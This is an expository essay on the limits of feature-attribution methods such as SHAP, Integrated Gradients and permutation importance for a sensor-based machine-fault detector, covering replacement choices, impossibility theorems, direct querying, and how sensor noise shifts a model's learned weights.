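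Sobol indices can also explain a single prediction. Fel and colleagues multiply the regions of one image by random masks that fade them to varying degrees, then compute the masks' indices using only queries to the model. They report results as good as or better than those of other black-box methods, with at least half as many queries.

Averaging local scores can also produce global ones. Zhu and Apley point out that Shapley values averaged over the data are zero for every feature in a linear model, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. Software therefore averages their absolute values or squares, and the resulting global scores are no longer complete.

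The table lists each method's demands. The first five rows are for one window, and the last two assume 1,000 windows.

| Method | Access | Cost with 7,168 features | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | weights | 1 backward pass | sensitivity to tiny changes |
| Integrated Gradients | weights | about 50 backward passes | output change along a path from a baseline |
| Occlusion | queries | 7,169 queries | sensitivity to one replacement value |
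| Shapley values (sampled) | queries, example data | 1.4 million queries | output change averaged over orders |
| LIME | queries | at least 7,169 queries | average sensitivity in a neighbourhood |
| Permutation importance | queries, data, targets | 36 million queries | model reliance |
| Total Sobol index | queries, data | 7 million queries | half the typical effect, as a share of output variance |

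None of these methods retrains the model, so none of them measures necessity directly.

### Marginal or conditional replacement

Most of these methods have to replace a feature's value with another value. Shapley values require v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known. An analyst can fill in the other features by marginal replacement, which ignores the values of the known features, or by conditional replacement, which takes them into account.

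Suppose two accelerometers have readings x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so that a reading of 2 on one implies 1.8 on the other on average. The model is f = x₁, which ignores the second accelerometer, and both now read 2. With marginal replacement, x₁ gets a score of 2 and x₂ gets 0. With conditional replacement, the scores depend on the order in which the inputs are added. If x₁ is added first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 2 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ is added first, it raises the expected output to 1.8 and x₁ adds only 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, so x₂ gets 45% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

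Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Chen and colleagues, who coined the phrases "true to the model" and "true to the data", hold that the choice depends on the purpose. Zhu and Apley consider it a severe drawback of conditional replacement, and name Janzing and colleagues (2020) among those who raised it earlier. The case against conditional replacement is essentially causal. A model's inputs can be set independently, even if the sensors that usually supply them are correlated. If the second accelerometer fails, the output doesn't change, so an engineer who replaced it because of its score of 0.9 would waste her money.

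The case for conditional replacement is that the second accelerometer carries nearly all the information the model uses, which is useful to someone studying the machine rather than the model. But it would be misleading to call the resulting score "reliance" in any of the four senses.

Conditional replacement also lowers the scores of features that the model does use. For a linear model with coefficients β and features of variance 1, Zhu and Apley derive a permutation importance of 2β² under marginal replacement. If two features have a correlation of ρ, conditional replacement reduces the importance of each to 2β²(1 − ρ²). With β = 1 and ρ = 0.9, each feature's importance falls from 2 to 0.38, which is lower than the 0.5 for an unrelated third feature with half the coefficient.

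The low score is reasonable as a measure of necessity, though Zhu and Apley regard it as misleading. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that for linear models the conditional score is about twice the accuracy lost by dropping the feature and retraining. Without the first accelerometer, a retrained model would lose only 0.19, because the second would make up for most of the loss.

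### Impossible readings

Marginal replacement has a different problem because it creates inputs that could never occur. If an analyst shuffles one of the motor's three phase currents and leaves the other two alone, the currents no longer sum to zero, and the detector has to classify a reading that no motor with this wiring can produce. In Hooker and Mentch's example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

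To test how correlation between features affects permutation importance, researchers simulated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for the first five features and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the other five. All the features were independent except the first two, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, the researchers generated 50 data sets of 2,000 examples, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on each, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

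With independent features, all three models gave rankings that matched the weights. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked the first two features above the other three with the same weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The linear model's ranking did not change. Shuffling therefore causes the error only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, which is nearly always the case when a neural network uses sensor data.

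Hooker and Mentch trace the error to extrapolation. In a simpler simulation, the target depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁. The data formed a narrow diagonal band in the square of possible values, but the shuffled points filled the whole square. A decision tree has no data in the empty corners, so it can only reuse an average from one end of the band or the other, which makes its output there depend on x₂ as well. Neural networks fail differently, and the predictions of a hundred networks trained on data of this kind agreed inside the band but diverged outside it.

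These scores are still literally true to the model, because the trained forest does respond to x₂ in the corners. But the data never determined that response, so the score describes an accident of training, like the weight on the thermocouple stuck at 20 °C.

SHAP has the same weakness when it fills in features from their marginal distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices, which average about 22.5 in the data. The model was accurate, with an R² of 0.92 on test data. For one house with an actual value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the property tax rate a score of 448. The software had averaged over predictions for artificial versions of the house, some as low as −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest's predictions cannot fall outside the range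 of prices in its training data.

### Restricted permutations and accumulated local effects

Hooker and Mentch recommend dropping the feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, or replacing it with values drawn conditionally on the other features. These methods avoid testing the model on combinations of inputs that are missing from the training data. But the first two measure how necessary the feature is, and the third comes close to doing so for linear models. The first two also describe a retrained model rather than the installed one.

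Borgonovo and colleagues propose a restricted permutation that doesn't require retraining the model. It converts each feature's readings to ranks, then converts the ranks to positions on a bell curve. It predicts the chosen feature's positions from those of the other features and shuffles the prediction errors among the examples. It then adds the shuffled errors to the predictions and converts the results back to ordinary readings. The conversion uses ranks, so no new reading can fall outside the recorded range. A second version uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations.

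They tested both on Hooker and Mentch's simulation. When the correlation is 0.9, the correct conditional importance of the first two features drops from 0.167 to 0.033. The restricted scores were close to the correct value for the linear model and the neural network, and varied more for the forest. In the Boston regression, the importance of one zoning variable fell from about 220 to 0.72 with the rank-based method, but only to 54 with knockoffs. Such a large gap between two methods with the same aim suggests that at least one is unreliable on real data.

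The simulation was also a favourable test. Both methods have a guarantee only if the features follow a bell-shaped joint distribution once their ranks are converted. Hooker and Mentch's features do so by construction, but sensor readings may not. For example, if an unbalanced shaft wobbles in a circle, the readings from two accelerometers at right angles trace a ring. Their correlation is zero, and the best prediction of one from the other is its average. Shuffling the prediction errors is therefore the same as shuffling the readings, and many of the new points land in the empty middle of the ring.

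Accumulated local effects avoid large replacements by dividing a feature's range into K intervals and moving each example only within its own interval. For each example, the analyst sets the feature to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge, keeps the other features fixed, and takes the difference between the two predictions. She averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get a curve of the feature's effect. Zhu and Apley extend this to interactions by joining the individual differences into many separate curves instead of averaging them, and use the variance of all the curves as the importance score. This requires two queries per example for each feature.

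One test used 100 neural networks, each trained on 200 fresh examples of two strongly correlated features that mattered about equally. On average, every method gave the two features about equal scores. But the Shapley scores for the worst network were 0.689 and 0.005, against correct values of roughly 0.29 and 0.30. The worst accumulated scores were 0.202 and 0.379. In a second test, with 10,000 examples, shuffling a random forest's inputs ranked a feature with no interactions above one that should have ranked higher, while the accumulated scores ranked them correctly. The accumulated scores were also faster to compute, taking up to about 3 seconds per feature on a laptop, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values.

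Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other scores based on accumulated local effects and had less success. One averages the squared differences without first adding them up. For a linear model with weight β on a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, split into K equal intervals, this score is β²/(2K²), so doubling the number of intervals divides it by four. The other score divides each difference by the interval's width. It gave the two correlated features the same importance as the other three features with a weight of 1.

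Whether that last result is a success depends on what "reliance" means. Zhu and Apley would count it as correct, because they want a linear term's score to depend only on its own coefficient. Borgonovo and colleagues use conditional importance as their ground truth, and by that measure the two correlated features rank below a feature with half their weight. The two teams measure different things, so testing against either standard can't show which one an engineer needs.

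Making only small changes to an input does not solve every problem with sensor data. Any change to a single phase current breaks the rule that the three currents sum to zero. Likewise, any change to one of 1,024 nearly identical temperature readings disrupts the pattern they share.

### Grouping by channel or time window

Treating several features as one unit reduces computation and produces fewer impossible readings. An analyst can replace all 1,024 readings of a channel at once with the same channel's readings from another real window, so the new stream is at least plausible. If she treats the three phase currents as one group, they still sum to zero after the swap. With seven channels there are only 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so she can compute exact Shapley values. Dividing each channel into four time slices gives 28 groups and 268 million combinations, so she has to sample again.

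Scoring features as a group can also reveal effects that are absent from the individual scores. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₂ and both features have variance 1. Each feature has a permutation importance of 2, whatever their correlation. Shuffling them as a pair gives 2·Var(x₁ + x₂), which is 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9 and 0.4 if it is −0.9. Hooker and Mentch note that this joint importance cannot be recovered from the separate scores. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs jointly and then retrain the model.

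However, the scores depend on how the features are grouped. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, and the scores were concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Grouping also affects Shapley values, though less obviously. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with baseline zero, each feature gets 1/3. If x₁ comes from one sensor and the other two from a second sensor, adding up the feature scores gives the second sensor 2/3, but treating each sensor as a single unit gives each 1/2. This choice could matter a great deal in the bearing study, where each phase of current supplied far more features than the microphone.

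Grouping readings by channel hides when the important ones occurred, and opposite effects within a channel may cancel. Grouping by time also causes problems for rotating machines. A crack in the outer ring causes several impacts per turn of the shaft, so a 40-millisecond window contains many similar ones. When one slice is removed, the detector may still report the crack with full confidence from the rest. As with the paired alarms, every slice could then get a score near zero even though the model depends entirely on the impacts. Replacing a slice can also leave an abrupt jump at each edge, which resembles an impact in accelerometer data.

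## What theorems say attribution scores cannot show

Even when the baseline, replacement and grouping are sensible, the engineer may not be able to answer her question from a score. Suppose the thermocouple gets a high positive score for "cracked outer ring". She may want to know whether the alarm would clear if the housing were five degrees cooler, or whether the model responds to temperature at all near the current reading. Several theorems limit what she can infer about such questions from scores when the model is flexible.

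### Equal scores, opposite slopes

The difficulty appears even in models with a single input x. If the baseline is 0 and the actual reading is 1, a complete method must give x the score f(1) − f(0), because there are no other features to share it with. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give this score.

| Model | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
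| x | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| x − x² | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.11 |

The models x and 3x − 2x² have the same score, but increasing the reading from 1 raises the output of x and lowers the output of 3x − 2x². The output of 3x − 2x² peaks at 1.125 when x = 0.75 and is falling at x = 1, which can't be seen by comparing only the two endpoints. In the model x − x², the input gets a score of 0, as an unused input would, even though a small change in the reading changes the output.

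Models that behave identically near the reading can also get different scores. Suppose a model outputs 2 − x when x is above 0.5, and below that its output follows a straight line to some value at x = 0. The score is 1 if that value is 0, and −4 if it is 5.

### From scores to a coin toss

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem has premises about the model, the attribution method and how someone uses the scores.

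The model must come from a class rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight pieces. Neural networks satisfy this easily. Many use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The function 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) needs only two such units. It rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1 and passes through 1 at x = 1. It therefore has the same score and slope at x = 1 as 3x − 2x².

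The attribution method must be complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The table above therefore still holds if we add 7,167 other inputs to each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, as having both too.

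Finally, the user tests a hypothesis about the model using only the scores. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays constant when the temperature reading moves within some neighbourhood of its current value, and the alternative that the output varies noticeably. The user may choose any rule for turning scores into a verdict, including one that involves chance. The test's specificity is the probability that it accepts a true null hypothesis. Its sensitivity, which is unrelated to a model's sensitivity to an input, is the probability that it rejects a false one. The theorem uses the value of each probability for the model that makes it lowest.

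A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Rejecting at random 30% of the time, regardless of the scores, gives a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. These add up to 1, as they do for any other rate of random rejection. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear method, and every test that uses only its scores, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Without further assumptions about the model, the user therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

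The proof generalises the example of the line joined to an arbitrary value at 0. For any behaviour near the reading and any score, we can draw a function that behaves that way near the reading and bend it elsewhere until its value at the baseline produces that score. So a model that is flat near the reading can have the same scores as one that varies there. A test that uses only the scores must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability r for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity is at most r.

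The construction works only if at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood, because it needs space there to change the function's shape. If the method used a single baseline inside the neighbourhood, a non-zero score for a one-feature model would prove that the output varies within the neighbourhood.

### Trained networks and easier models

The theorem establishes that misleading models exist, but training might rarely produce them. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data. They computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features and compared the scores with how each network behaved. One task was to infer whether the output rose or fell with a feature, and the other was to infer whether it varied with the feature at all. They then plotted sensitivity against specificity for tests based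 on the scores.

The results lay near the diagonal that random guessing would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues highlight the rising-or-falling task on a wine-quality data set and the flat-or-varying task on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also warn against judging such tests by accuracy alone. If a network is flat in 90% of cases, someone who always answers "flat" is right 90% of the time without looking at the scores.

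These results suggest that the theorem applies to more than contrived functions. But both tasks concern behaviour close to the input, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline. For a one-feature model, the score is exactly the difference between the output at the given reading and the output at the baseline.

The theorem does not apply to simpler models, such as linear ones. In a linear model, the Integrated Gradients score is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so dividing the score by that distance gives the slope. Someone who knew that the model was linear could rule out 3x − 2x² and correctly conclude from the score of 1 that the slope was +1. A weaker restriction helps with some questions. If a vendor builds a detector whose output can never fall as vibration rises, a positive score for above-baseline vibration shows that the output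 rose somewhere on the path from the baseline, although it may be flat at the current reading.

Another way to avoid the problem is to drop completeness. The plain gradient of 3x − 2x² at x = 1 is −1, which is correct for small changes but a poor guide to larger ones. As x falls from 1, the output stays above its starting value of 1 only until x reaches 0.5, and at x = 0.4 it is 0.88. The gradient alone doesn't show how large a change it can reliably predict.

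Comparing scores at several inputs also works for a one-feature model. The score of 3x − 2x² is 1 at a reading of 1 and 0.88 at a reading of 1.1, which shows that the output falls. But the difference between the two scores is f(1.1) − f(1), which two queries to the model would also give.

### Advice that has to jump

A loan applicant or a plant engineer often wants to know which way to change an input. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a limit on such advice that doesn't depend on completeness or linearity.

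In this theorem, the list of scores is treated as a direction in which to move the input. An attribution is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever a person can achieve a large enough improvement by moving their input at most a distance δ, the scores point towards an input that achieves it. The attribution is robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. The improvement can be any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, as long as it is achievable in principle and not already met without changing the input. For any such goal and any δ above zero, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

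The model f = x² shows why. Suppose the person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right by 2 adds 4 + 4x to the output, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. Moving left by 2 adds 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75. The score must therefore be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75. A continuous score must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction even though moving either way would work.

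One of the team ran into a version of this problem while trying to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In the example this inspired, a model accepts a photograph if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected photograph, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave every pixel a very small negative score, and a version of LIME with the person and the background marked by hand gave every pixel a large positive score. Darkening the background would have worked, but none of these scores would have helped someone find that change. They could at most have led someone to brighten or darken the whole picture, which doesn't change the contrast.

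Integrated Gradients can even point the wrong way. For f = e^(−x²), a single bump centred on 0, with a baseline of 0, the score is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at x = 3 who wants to lower the output and can move by at most 2 should move right, away from the bump, but the negative score points left.

Linear classifiers avoid the conflict, as does any continuous classifier whose acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only acceptable inputs. The direction to the nearest acceptable input is then unique and changes smoothly. For other sets, that direction is still correct advice, but it changes abruptly wherever two acceptable inputs are tied for nearest. Such points are usually rare, though Fokkema and colleagues point out that everyone whose input is close to one is affected.

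They would give up robustness before recourse, and they suggest reporting several directions at once to avoid the choice. That seems particularly sensible for noisy sensors, because noise alone could put two windows from an unchanged machine on either side of a jump, and the engineer would get opposite advice from them.

### How much a score rules out

We can also judge a score by which possible models it rules out. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of all functions the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. Learning the prediction f(x) removes every function that disagrees with it. Learning the explanation then removes every function that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step lowers the set's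 Rademacher complexity.

That complexity is measured on randomly chosen inputs, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. It is how well, on average, the best-matching function in the set fits those labels. If the explanation doesn't lower the complexity, the functions that remain can fit random labels as well as before.

If a model is linear and has one input, knowing that f(1) = 1 narrows it down to the lines through that point. The gradient is informative here because knowing the slope as well leaves only one line. But other models may contain tiny, steep wiggles. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient isn't informative about functions of this kind, or about differentiable functions in general, because one can change the slope at a single point without noticeably changing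 anything else.

SHAP uses much more of the input space but has the same problem with decision trees of unlimited depth. With marginal replacement, its scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other points using leaves small enough to exclude all inputs that share a value, and can still have the required average. A tree of limited depth has a limited number of leaves, so SHAP becomes informative about it.

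Duplicate sensors make this problem worse. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, so the real data lie on the diagonal of a square. They divide the square into a grid and allow any function that is constant within each cell and averages zero over the data. SHAP with marginal replacement also uses the function's outputs in cells off the diagonal, where no real data occur. Changing those outputs changes the scores but not the predictions on real data, so the scores are not informative about how the model treats real readings.

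However, the standard for calling an explanation informative is demanding. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP fails it for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP gives the exact difference between each feature's contribution and its average contribution in such a model. SHAP is enough for an engineer who wants only that number. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only cover one decision, and reply that one can't judge an explanation method from isolated points because every practical method also probes the model at other inputs. Their standard is appropriate for an auditor who wants to generalise from one decision to others. It also applies to the engineer if she asks what the detector would do at a different temperature.

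The "simple functions" in the title include more than linear models and shallow trees. The gradient is informative about functions whose slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly, and other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. A developer can also guarantee that the gradient is stable near a given input. For example, if the slope at the current reading is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit, it stays positive at every reading less than 0.5 away.

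*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking correlated features. Suppose two equally accurate models rank two accelerometers in opposite orders, as f = x₁ and f = x₂ do when the readings are identical. Then no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same whichever model one trains, and always place one accelerometer above the other. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. The average is more stable, but it describes a collection of models rather than the one detector installed at the plant.

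### Querying the model directly

Many questions that attribution scores cannot answer are easy to answer once they are stated exactly. To find out whether the alarm would clear if the housing were five degrees cooler, the engineer can subtract five from every temperature reading in the window and query the detector once. This shows what the detector would output for the altered window, without any assumption about the shape of the function.

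Establishing that the output is flat over a whole range takes more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues show that random queries can do this reliably if the model's maximum steepness is known. Suppose the range is one unit wide, the output changes by at most 1 per unit, and the engineer wants to detect any departure of 0.2 or more from the current output. She queries random points in the range and rejects flatness if any output differs from the current one. If the model is flat, she never rejects flatness, so the specificity is 1.

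If the output differs from its original value by 0.2 at some point, it must also differ from that value everywhere less than 0.2 away from that point. Unless the point is too close to an end of the range, the output therefore differs over at least 40% of the range. The chance that n queries all miss this region is at most 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give a sensitivity of at least 92%. If the point is at the very end, the region may cover only 20% of the range, and she then needs 11 queries to reach 90%.

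The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. With ten features, the share of the space that shows the departure may be only 0.4¹⁰, or about one part in 9,500. The table gives the queries needed for a sensitivity of 90%, assuming that the output changes by no more than the largest change in any one feature. The last column is for an evenly spaced grid with three values per feature, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range. This grid catches every such departure because every point in the space is close enough to a grid point.

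| Features varied together | Random, departure well inside the range | Random, departure in a corner | Even grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,200 | 243 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | 209 million | 220 trillion | 3.5 billion |

An engineer cannot feasibly vary all 7,168 readings in a window freely, but she seldom needs to. Varying one reading at a time, with three queries for each, takes 21,504 queries, far fewer than the 1.4 million that the sampled Shapley values took. To study sensor drift, she can add the same offset to all 1,024 readings in a channel, which turns the channel into a single feature. Testing the seven channels separately takes 21 queries, and testing every combination of their offsets on the grid takes 2,187.

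Without a known bound on the model's maximum steepness, no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike between the tested points. Doubling the bound roughly doubles the number of random queries needed for one feature, but multiplies it by about a thousand for ten features. A detector whose output swings from "healthy" to "cracked" over a very small change in vibration could therefore require many queries to check.

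Even with a known bound on steepness, the attribution scores in the one-dimensional examples could not distinguish the models x and 3x − 2x². Between 0 and 1.1, neither model's slope exceeds 3 in size, and both models can produce a score of 1. A single query at 1.1 would distinguish them, because it would return 1.1 for the first and 0.88 for the second.

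## How unequal sensor noise changes what a model learns

Queries and attribution scores describe only the trained detector. Noise in the recordings affected what that detector learned, and for linear models we can calculate exactly how much the noise changed each weight.

### Two sensors reading one signal

Suppose two accelerometers measure the same vibration s, which has mean 0 and variance V, and the model's task is to estimate s. Each reading is xᵢ = s + nᵢ, where the noise nᵢ has mean 0 and variance σᵢ² and is independent of the signal and of the other sensor's noise. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its mean squared error is

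(1 − w₁ − w₂)²·V + w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²

The part with V comes from signal that the model fails to reproduce, and the rest is noise that it lets through. At the best weights, a small change in either weight leaves the error unchanged, which requires

wᵢ = V·(1 − w₁ − w₂) / σᵢ²

The numerator is the same for both sensors, so each weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ², called the sensor's precision. The same holds for any number of sensors. If P is the sum of their precisions, the weights add up to VP/(1 + VP).

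If the signal variance is 1 and the noise variances are 0.25 and 1, the noise precisions are 4 and 1. The weights then add up to 5/6, and the quieter sensor gets four fifths of that total.

| | Quiet sensor | Noisy sensor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Weight (the plain gradient) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 4 to 1 |
| Permutation importance | 1.11 | 0.11 | 10 to 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.59 | 0.19 | 3.2 to 1 |
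| Extra error after removal and retraining | 0.333 | 0.033 | 10 to 1 |

For squared error, permutation importance is 2wᵢ² times the variance of the readings, including noise. This is 2 × 0.667² × 1.25 = 1.11 for the quiet sensor and 2 × 0.167² × 2 = 0.11 for the noisy one. With marginal replacement, the SHAP score for one reading is wᵢxᵢ. If the readings follow a bell curve, the average absolute score is about 0.80 times the weight times the standard deviation of the readings. The ratio of the two sensors' average absolute SHAP scores is therefore the square root of the ratio of their permutation importances.

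Every score in the table is correct, and all of them rank the quiet sensor first, but both sensors measure the same vibration. If the plant replaced the noisy accelerometer with a second quiet one and retrained the model, both would have a permutation importance of 0.49. (The precision rule depends on the noise being independent. With correlated noise, even a sensor that reads the signal can get a negative weight.)

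The number of readings matters too. Suppose the quiet sensor supplies one reading, while the noisy sensor supplies 1,024 readings of the same unchanging signal, each with its own independent error. The quiet sensor's reading is still ten times as important as any single reading from the noisy one. But the noisy sensor's readings have a combined precision of 1,024, against 4 for the quiet sensor. Shuffling all 1,024 together raises the error by 1.98, whereas shuffling the quiet reading raises it by 0.00004. A ranking of individual features would therefore put the quiet sensor first, even though the model could more easily do without it than without the noisy sensor.

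### Shrinking weights

Sensors usually measure different quantities, and noise then affects how important those quantities appear. Statisticians study this under the name errors-in-variables. Suppose the target depends on a true quantity z with slope β, but the model receives x = z + e, where the error e is independent of everything else. The best linear slope is

Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = β · Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(e))

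The fraction multiplying β is called the reliability ratio (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026, *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*). It is 1 for a perfect sensor and 0.5 for a sensor whose noise variance equals the variance of the quantity it measures. Sensor noise spreads the data points horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. Noise in the target moves the points vertically and leaves the slope the same on average.

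More data doesn't restore the slope. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, Ting (2024) simulated 10,000 examples with a true slope of 2, and the average fitted slopes matched the formula at every noise level. In astronomy, models tend to make predictions that are too low for extreme high cases and too high for extreme low ones. Ting showed that input noise alone can produce this pattern, which astronomers often blamed on poor training or a shortage of extreme examples.

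Ting calls the smaller slope a bias, which is correct if the goal is to learn β, but it gives better predictions from noisy readings. If y = z and both the signal and the noise have variance 1, a model with the true slope of 1 passes all the noise into its predictions and has a mean squared error of 1. A model with a slope of 0.5 has an error of 0.5. A training procedure that minimises squared error should therefore shrink the weight.

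With several independent features, noise multiplies each weight by that feature's reliability ratio λ. Noise also spreads out the readings, so it multiplies permutation importance by λ and mean absolute SHAP by √λ. Unequal noise can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose y = z₁ + 1.2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1. Perfect sensors would give permutation importances of 2 and 2.88. If the noise variances are 0.25 and 1, the reliability ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, and the importances become 1.6 and 1.44.

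Noise shrinks the coefficients of curved terms more than those of linear terms. When the standard deviation of the signal is ten times that of the noise, a linear coefficient shrinks by about 1%. By Ting's approximation, the coefficient of a squared term shrinks by about 4% and that of a cubed term by about 8%. The exact loss depends on how the true values are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the coefficient of a squared term shrinks by only 2%.

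### A cleaner proxy takes over

When features are correlated, noise can also shift weight from one quantity to another. Suppose a fault score y equals the temperature inside a bearing, z₁, scaled to have variance 1. A thermocouple reads x₁, which is z₁ plus noise of variance 1. A current clamp measures the motor's load, x₂, without noise, and x₂ also has variance 1. Load has no direct effect on the score, but its correlation with the bearing's temperature is 0.8 because a loaded motor runs hotter.

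At the best weights, the prediction must have the same covariance with each reading as the target does. This gives two equations:

- 2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1
- 0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0.8

The solution is w₁ = 0.26 and w₂ = 0.59. The model relies mainly on the current clamp, although the target is a temperature and the model has a thermocouple. Repeating the calculation for other amounts of thermocouple noise shows how the weight shifts to the clamp as that noise increases.

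| Thermocouple noise variance | Weight: thermocouple | Weight: clamp | Permutation importance: thermocouple | Permutation importance: clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 0.5625 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.08 |

The permutation importances are equal at a noise variance of 0.5625 because the thermocouple's correlation with the bearing's true temperature is then 1/√1.5625 = 0.8, the same as the clamp's. With any more noise, the clamp's correlation is higher.

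Noise in one sensor can even reverse the sign of another sensor's weight. If load (z₂) slightly lowered the fault score at a given temperature, so that y = z₁ − 0.3z₂, the clamp's weight would be −0.3 + 0.59 = 0.29, and an engineer who read the model's slopes would conclude that load raises the score. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, a 2026 comparison of statistical corrections, warns that the direction and size of the bias can be unpredictable, particularly when several inputs are noisy.

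For any number of features, the weights follow from the additive error model in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026). Let Σ_z be the table of variances and covariances of the true quantities, Σₑ the noise covariance, and β the list of true slopes. With plenty of data, the fitted weights approach

w = (Σ_z + Σₑ)⁻¹ Σ_z β

If Σₑ is zero, this reduces to β. Otherwise each weight may depend on the noise of every sensor and on every correlation between the quantities.

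Proxies cause a related problem for neural networks. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses data in which a "core" feature determines the label, apart from some noise, while a "spurious" feature depends on the label, with noise of its own, through a relationship that may differ in other data. Roughly, standard training is guaranteed to learn features that remain useful when that relationship changes only if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. The core noise here affects the link between the feature and the label rather than a sensor's reading, but a noisy sensor would weaken that link in much the same way.

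### Noise as a penalty on slopes

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so a general account has to use the slope of the network's output with respect to each feature. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) proves that adding small random noise to a network's inputs during training is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a penalty on steep slopes. (Tikhonov regularization uses penalties that favour smooth functions.) Bishop gave every input the same noise variance, but his derivation also works if feature i has its own variance σᵢ².

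Let f be the model, z the true inputs, ξᵢ the noise on feature i, gᵢ the slope of f with respect to that feature, and hᵢⱼ the rate at which gᵢ changes with feature j. For small noise,

f(z + ξ) ≈ f(z) + Σ ξᵢgᵢ + ½ Σ Σ ξᵢξⱼhᵢⱼ

Substitute this into the squared error (f(z + ξ) − y)² and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, and so do products of the noise on two different features, because their noise is independent. Each ξᵢ² averages to σᵢ². Ignoring higher powers of the noise, the result is

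E[(f(z) − y)²] + Σ σᵢ²·E[gᵢ²] + Σ σᵢ²·E[(f(z) − y)·hᵢᵢ]

The last sum is negligible for the best function. Without noise, that function would output the average target for each input, and small noise shifts it by an amount proportional to the noise variances. The average of f(z) − y at any input is therefore about as small as σ², and multiplying it by σᵢ² makes it smaller still. Training then amounts to minimising

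E[(f(z) − y)²] + Σ σᵢ²·E[gᵢ²]

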